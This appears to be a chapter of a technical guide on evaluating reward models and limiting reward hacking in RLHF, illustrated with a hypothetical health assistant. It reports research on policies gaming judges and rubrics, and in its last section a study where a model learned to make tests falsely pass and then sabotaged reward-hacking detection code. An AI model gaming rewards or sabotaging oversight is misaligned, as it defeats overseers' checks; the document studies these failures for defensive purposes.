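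## Testing a reward model before training on it

If a reward model consistently makes the same mistake, an assistant trained on it will learn that mistake. Finding the mistake before training takes far less work than repairing the assistant afterward. The health developer can start with tests that take minutes and save the ones that need doctors for reward models that pass.

### Accuracy on new judgments

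The simplest test is to set aside some of the evaluators' judgments, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model picks the response people preferred in the pairs set aside. The developer should keep all the pairs from a prompt together, because two pairs about the same headache are too similar for one to be used in training and the other in the test. A test on 200 pairs costs $4,600 in doctors' labels. If the true accuracy is 75%, the result could easily be six points too high or too low, so this test can't tell apart two reward models that differ by two points. The developer also shouldn't expect 100%, because the doctors will disagree on some pairs.

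Public benchmarks offer more questions, with clearer answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If its errors were independent, a reward model that scores the good response above any given bad one 80% of the time would score it above all three only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

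The table shows the benchmark's six domains and the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6% |
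| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other responses are equally right | 81.2% |

Its average of 84.1% is the highest in the latest version of the results. INF-ORM, from 2024, scores 76.5%. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Scores above 90% in *R-Align* come from an easier version of the benchmark that splits each prompt into three pairs and leaves out Ties.

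The Ties questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have many right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers' scores is larger than the differences among the right answers' scores. The health assistant also has many good ways to tell someone to see a doctor. If the reward model scores one of them much higher than the others, training will make the assistant repeat it.

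About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which matters because reward models may have trained on older test prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with the prompts in the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues collected bad answers to the factuality questions from models' natural mistakes and also by prompting models to insert subtle errors. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes. The health developer should therefore test on its assistant's real mistakes as well as on errors that doctors have inserted, which may be easier to detect.

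Running several benchmarks of this kind adds little. Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests. Breaking down the results within a benchmark can be more useful. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a method for removing bias raised a reward model's accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered it on the easy ones from 87.6% to 82.0%, so the average rose by less than two points.

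A single passing score for reward models is hard to defend, because models with very different scores can train equally good assistants. Still, *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer tasks, gives about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for training. The best judge it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

### Whether a higher score produces a better assistant

In one of two tests, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87. A developer can run a similar test without generating responses by using the PPE Correctness benchmark, which supplies 32 responses for each of its 2,555 prompts, according to *Diffusion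 Reward Models* (2026).

In the second test, the team used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to Tülu, decent or good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched to Tülu, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
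| Not matched to Tülu | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

A very low score was a useful warning, but among the nine decent matched models, a higher score brought no visible benefit. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The nine policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, so this result doesn't mean that worse reward models are better.

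The mismatches mattered more. Three of the five unmatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a relative of Tülu with different post-training. The other two started from Tülu but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.6, raised Tülu's average by only 0.4 points. Yet it gave the best results of the 17 reward models when used only to choose among 16 finished responses.

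Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should build the reward model from the same model family as the policy and train it on similar prompts. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from one policy and five mismatched reward models, and it's not clear from the experiment why a mismatch does so much harm.

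Better reward models sometimes produce better policies. In its own tests, Skywork found a large gain from its newer reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 72 billion parameters produced a better chat model than one with 7 billion. Training with the smaller one mainly made the answers longer. But *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably predict a better result, and that how easily a policy could game the reward model mattered more. Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies better than other benchmarks do, though only for personalised answers.

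### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation for the weak link between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for that prompt:

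V(x) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

The responses y come from the policy about to start training, and r̄(x) is their mean score. The argument has four steps.

1. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely. If the policy's usual responses all score about the same, none of them is far above average, and each update changes very little.
2. The changes also stay small for a long time. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance averaged over the training prompts.
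3. Squeezing all the scores together leaves their order intact. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still teach more slowly than a much less accurate one.
4. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write. A reward model that separates one assistant's answers clearly may hardly separate another's, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

Suppose the health assistant writes the careful headache answer half the time and the list of causes the other half. If a reward model scores them 1.9 and 0.8, the variance of its scores is 0.55², or about 0.30. Another reward model ranks them in the same order but scores them 1.36 and 1.34, so its variance is 0.01², or 0.0001. The minimum training time in the second step is then about 14 times as long with this reward model.

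Razin's team put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by 100 would widen the gaps between scores. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives gibberish a very low score but scores all of the assistant's plausible answers about the same.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. One reward model, trained only on Pythia's own responses, correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of those responses and 63.0% of pairs by other models. Another, trained only on other models' responses, correctly ranked 58.7% of the Pythia pairs and 76.2% of the pairs by other models. The second would do better on a public benchmark, but they found that training on reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward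 hacking.

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores the researchers had deliberately compressed into a narrow range. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, true quality under the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall, because high variance also speeds up learning from wrong scores.

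*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, shows that some reward model errors hardly affect training. Suppose the assistant's answers score 1.5 on average, and the reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order, scoring them 0.3 and 0.5. Training will usually make both less likely anyway. Shang's team therefore proposes a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a mistake when every worse answer scores below the assistant's average.

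An error in the reward model's scores can even help training. If the list of headache causes is mediocre but much more common than the best answer, training on perfectly accurate scores can first make the list even more common, then stall there for a long time. Scoring the list too low avoids this. The group saw a related effect when it trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half marks for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one. A rubric that awards partial marks has the same risk.

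In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A score computed in advance can't yet replace a short trial run with the assistant the developer wants to train.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model also writes reasons, which a developer can check. *R-Align*, a paper from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. It also used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of reasoning, code and chat, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

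The team looks for what it calls spurious correctness, a right verdict based on unsound reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses a bulleted list. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. The team checks the judge's reasons by meta-judging, in which one model grades another's assessment.

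1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation of why the better response is better. It combines evaluators' comments where they exist. Otherwise it sees only the label and has to work out the reasons.
2. The meta-judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, picks out the decisive points in this reference, such as a factual error.
3. It checks whether the reward model's assessment names those points. Vague praise such as "more detailed" doesn't count.
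4. The assessment passes only if its reasons agree with the reference.

The fidelity score is the share of response pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasons are sound. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B picked the better response 74.7% of the time, but its reasons were unsound in 59.0% of those cases. Its fidelity score was therefore 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%. Qwen3-14B picked the better response 74.1% of the time, with unsound reasons in 40.0% of those cases, so it scored about 44%.

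Fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks. But the correlations seem to come from only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast. For the six judges whose policies have published scores, the correlation is about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. The test may therefore be most useful for spotting an unusually bad judge.

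One of the six is an exception. Training Qwen3-14B only to give the right verdict raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with this judge still did slightly better, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised the judge's fidelity score to 54.0% and the policy's average to 61.7.

Another weakness is the reliance on Gemini for both the references and the checks, especially since Gemini also got the best fidelity scores. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini on the 53 cases they checked, but all 53 came from one benchmark and one judge. A response can also be better for several valid reasons, and the check may reject a valid reason that the reference left out. The health developer could ask doctors to note their main reason on a few hundred test pairs and use those notes as the reference. If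 the reward comes from a rubric, doctors should compare its criteria with their own, as RubricBench does.

### What the reward model values

A scalar reward model gives no reasons, but a developer can try to infer its preferences from its scores. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO. It searches for a written rubric that makes a judge model choose as the reward model does. The best rubric is the one that minimises

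E[KL(P_RM(A preferred to B) ‖ P_judge(A preferred to B, given the rubric))]

averaged over many pairs of responses. If the reward model gives the careful headache answer a 75% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence for that pair is about 0.05. If the judge gives it only 25%, the divergence is about 0.55. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to bring the average down.

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
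2. A fixed judge model applies each rubric to the training pairs, and a program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. An update makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones.
4. The method rewrites the language model's instructions to include what worked and what didn't, and the cycle starts again.

Sodhi's team applied this to two reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubrics for the two models differed in ways that matter for health advice.

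| | General users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Direct, concrete help, even with small inaccuracies | Doing exactly what was asked, accurately |
| A doubtful premise | Tends to accept it | Avoids excessive validation |
| Missing information | Prefers a guess when the user invites one | Prefers one targeted question to a guess |
| Style | Confident and affirming | Short and natural, with few extras |

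If a user believes that two weeks of ibuprofen is harmless, the first reward model would probably favour an answer that agrees. The team likens this tendency to the sycophancy of the 2025 GPT-4o update. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because they also saw different prompts and responses.

In another test, a reward model trained on people's aesthetic judgments preferred an attractive web page whose buttons didn't work. The rubric ARGO found for this model weighted content and layout well above usability. The developers learned from this that they needed to add a separate check that pages work.

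For the general users, rubrics selected to match the reward model were about 76% accurate, while those selected to match people's original choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out random noise in people's choices. If they measured both figures by agreement with the reward model, as they did elsewhere, the rubrics selected to match it also had an advantage. Even a rubric with 76% accuracy fails to predict about a quarter of the reward model's choices, and some of those could reflect a dangerous preference.

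The team acknowledges two other limits. ARGO finds one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when the right criteria vary by task. It is also unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from the rubric and training on the edited version would remove the behaviour from the assistant.

The health developer should treat each bias that ARGO suggests as a guess to test. If the rubric seems to favour confidence, a doctor can write two versions of the same advice that differ only in how confident they sound. If the reward model consistently scores the more confident version higher, the guess was right.

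### A checklist

These tests can stop a developer from training on a bad reward model, but they can't guarantee a good result. Training produces responses unlike any in the tests, so the developer also has to monitor the run.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs and a public benchmark | The reward model learned almost nothing, or learned from reversed labels | It may judge this assistant's answers badly, or share the evaluators' mistakes |
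| Doctors' labels on the assistant's current answers | It works only on other models' responses | It may misjudge the new kinds of answer that training produces |
| Spread of scores on those answers | The scores are too close together to teach much | They may be far apart in the wrong order |
| Best of 16, judged by doctors | It picks poor answers from those the assistant already writes | Many rounds of training may find errors that one selection doesn't |
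| Reasons compared with doctors' notes | It reaches right verdicts through length or formatting | The written reasons may not be what produced the verdict, and a scalar model has none |
| Search for a rubric, then edited pairs | It has a strong general bias, such as accepting whatever the user believes | Rare biases, and those that nobody thought to test |
| Short trial run, judged by doctors | Training goes wrong early, for example by padding answers | Quality may fall later in a longer run |

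## Training on a reward model without teaching the model to game it

A reward model can pass every test before it is used in training and still fail during training. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Developers have to notice when true quality stops rising, and they can delay that point by making the reward harder to exploit.

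### How quality rises and then falls

True quality depends on people's judgments, so measuring it throughout many training runs would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response without new human labels, they could compare the training reward with the gold score at every stage.

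The training reward kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The table uses invented values, with α at 1 and β at 0.4.

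| d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), here e^1.5, or about 4.5. At d = 12.2 the health assistant would be no better than before training, and beyond that it would be worse, though its reward would probably still be rising.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. If β fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 and move to a distance of about 10.3. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels produced a clear improvement, but making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both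 peaked at almost the same distance.

Best-of-n selection followed a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

### Why more training can lower quality

One cause is random error, because the highest-scoring responses tend to be ones that the reward model happens to overrate. If its errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, random error makes the gains smaller than they look but can't make quality fall.

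They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the labelled data. For example, a reward model that learned to score 300-word health answers above 100-word ones may score 2,000-word answers higher still, even though no evaluator has seen an answer that long.

The setup leaves out two dangers. Evaluators' labels can be wrong, as when a doctor misses a drug interaction, so true quality could start to fall before the gold score does. A capable model might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

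### What later studies added

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described the results of DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements were used as a proxy for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

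Gao's team found no equally clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ measures how much true quality varies. When K is the smaller term, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the labels. When the logarithm is smaller, further training can't bring a real gain, because the labels contain no more information to support it. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

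They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the health developer, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would therefore cost about $207,000, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 would cost about $2.1 million and improve quality slightly less.

The fit was very close, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, using labels collected in advance, so the rule doesn't show how much it would help to collect new labels as a policy changes.

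### Training on a judge's mistakes

A rubric lets people read the standard that a model is trained to meet, but the model can still game the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), a study from Scale AI, distinguishes two causes. The judge model may credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

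To find the judge's mistakes, the team compared its grades with those of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which graded the same responses using the same rubrics. The table shows how several possible training judges compared with the panel's majority vote before training began.

| Judge model | Agreement, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Criteria wrongly rejected, medicine | Agreement, science |
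|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge and with GPT-4o-mini as a weak one. GPT-4o-mini is cheaper to run, and Gunjal and colleagues had used it as the judge when training Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics.

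Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud's team calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These figures probably understate the problem because they exclude any criterion that even one panel member accepted. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak judge in medicine.

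Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The error rate was much higher among the criteria it newly credited during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, including responses rewarded by mistake. A judge that seems accurate enough on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor choice for training.

HealthBench, which the team didn't use in training, showed a real loss of quality in the model trained with the weak judge. That model reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

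GPT-5.4 helped the team sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires a question about fever and one about a stiff neck, and the answer asks only about fever.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer says to see a doctor "if things get worse", and the judge assumes this covers sudden severe pain.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires a warning about stomach bleeding, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

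The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either judge.

### Training on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud's team had the panel of three models compare the original model with the one trained on medical rubrics with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

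Ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Overall quality fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science) than with the weak one (2.26 and 1.65).

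Criteria that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether claims were true or that something was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier for a doctor to list the warnings that an answer about headaches needs than to list every false or distracting sentence that an assistant might add.

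HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on criteria for including things, so a rising HealthBench score doesn't rule out this kind of hacking. But judges working without a rubric have biases of their own, and no doctors compared the two models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would solve the problem. The health developer could test that cheaply by adding a criterion for false claims and one for irrelevant material, then asking doctors to compare the resulting answers without seeing the rubric.

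### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending training, or returning to an earlier version, once true quality has peaked. The training reward can't show when quality has peaked. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, the reward was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

A KL penalty may have little more effect than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score, their measure of true quality, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

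Some developers limit the reward instead, as Meta did after version 12 of its chatbot model failed. A more direct method is to have people judge the current version at regular intervals. Having doctors compare 100 of the health assistant's answers with those of the starting model at each of five checkpoints would cost $11,500. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so doctors would notice a collapse but could miss a slow decline.

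Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to every test prompt with the rubric in its context. The developer then computes the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, both with and without the rubric. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to about −0.08, which means the policy now writes more like it does when given the rubric.

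With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but with the weak judge it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through. In each of the four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This makes the gap a promising warning sign that a policy is learning the judge's mistakes. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. It gave no warning in the strong-judge runs, where the panel preferred the original model once the rubric was removed.

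### Finding the point where hacking begins

Researchers can't easily test a warning system on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bias bonus

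The bonus is 1 if a response has a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the first step at which two measures pass set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the ordinary judge's score, and the share of high-scoring responses that have the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

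They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four biases on each of two datasets, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The earliest case began at step 68, with blessing phrases in health answers, and the latest at step 478, with self-praise in general instructions. Hacking started sooner when the favored feature was already about as common in good responses as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so improving the answers at first made it rarer. In health answers, the model exploited the bias towards blessing phrases almost 400 steps before the bias towards self-praise. Although the self-praise hack appeared later, training with that bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any added bias raised it to 47.4.

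The team then built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but not the added bias. It compares early responses with late ones, looks for a feature that has spread, and narrows down when the spread began. Over the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, or an average of 20 per run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total, depending on the language model behind it. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three runs.

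All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, and the policy was always the same small model. A real judge may have many biases at once, including some toward features that look like good writing.

### Ensembles and refreshed reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Suppose three models give the careful headache answer 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, and give a strange answer stuffed with warnings 2.9, 2.5 and 0.6. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.0 compared with 1.8. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the careful answer wins by 1.7 to 0.6. The models disagree sharply about the strange answer, which shows that its high scores are unreliable.

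Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The members of an ensemble, like the 100 heads that Asghari and colleagues used to choose pairs, can share an error, and comparing their scores won't reveal it. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, which matters most for generative reward models.

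Refreshing the reward model with labels on the policy's latest responses deals with the problem differently. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in true quality becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the invented values from before, training to a distance of 4.5 gives a gain of about 1.8 with one reward model and about 4.3 with four.

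That figure is almost certainly too optimistic. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They also expected their curve to fail over very short distances, so a developer can't keep gaining by dividing training into ever smaller rounds. New reward models don't remove the loss from random error either. Three refreshes of 10,000 comparisons each would cost the health developer $690,000. Labelling only the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees might reduce the bill.

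### Changing which criteria count

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, and opening every answer with a neat summary satisfies "well organised", training can reinforce that trick thousands of times. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. With eight criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, the reward counts only four. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same four, because group relative policy optimisation compares their scores. The judge still marks the full rubric in one request, so the method adds no judging work.

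The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for this model.

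| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. An ordinary run stopped at its peak would have scored higher than a dropout run that continued too long, by about ten points in science. Dropout is therefore better as protection against stopping late than as a substitute for stopping on time. It also doesn't always help, since dropping half the medical criteria left the late average unchanged for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters).

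Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "well organised" and "has a clear structure". At a 50% dropout rate, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, so a response that games them usually still gets some reward. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which removes this pair half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this raised the stronger judge's scores further. The health developer might want to exempt the warning about a stiff neck from dropout, but that criterion would then be a fixed target again, so it would need a more reliable judge.

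### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers often fix a reward only after a model has exploited it, as Cursor did with Composer's invalid commands. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for exploits before training.

1. A language model writes a rubric for a prompt.
2. An attacking model writes a bad response that is meant to satisfy every criterion. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious fault.
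3. A repairing model changes the rubric so that the bad response loses marks. A reviewing model checks that the new rubric covers the fault and keeps the other valid criteria.
4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. The attacker named Paris but said it was in Asia. An attacker could exploit the headache rubric the same way by giving every required warning and then adding that a stiff neck is harmless without a fever. The repair would be to add a criterion against that claim.

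Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best other method. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing actual bad responses.

The team also trained three small language models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. The team calls this indirect evidence that its method reduces reward hacking because, unlike the dropout study, it didn't track true quality during training. RubricArmor's attacker finds only faults that one language model can propose and another can confirm. For medical rubrics,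 doctors should write some of the attacks and check the repairs, since a mistaken repair would penalise good advice in every later training run.

### When learned hacking spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the original reward. Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

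As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, so a developer that tested only conversations could have missed the problem.

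Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the model from hacking, using more varied situations in its safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model trained to break rules learns to break them elsewhere, and a model with permission to exploit the tests isn't breaking a rule. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

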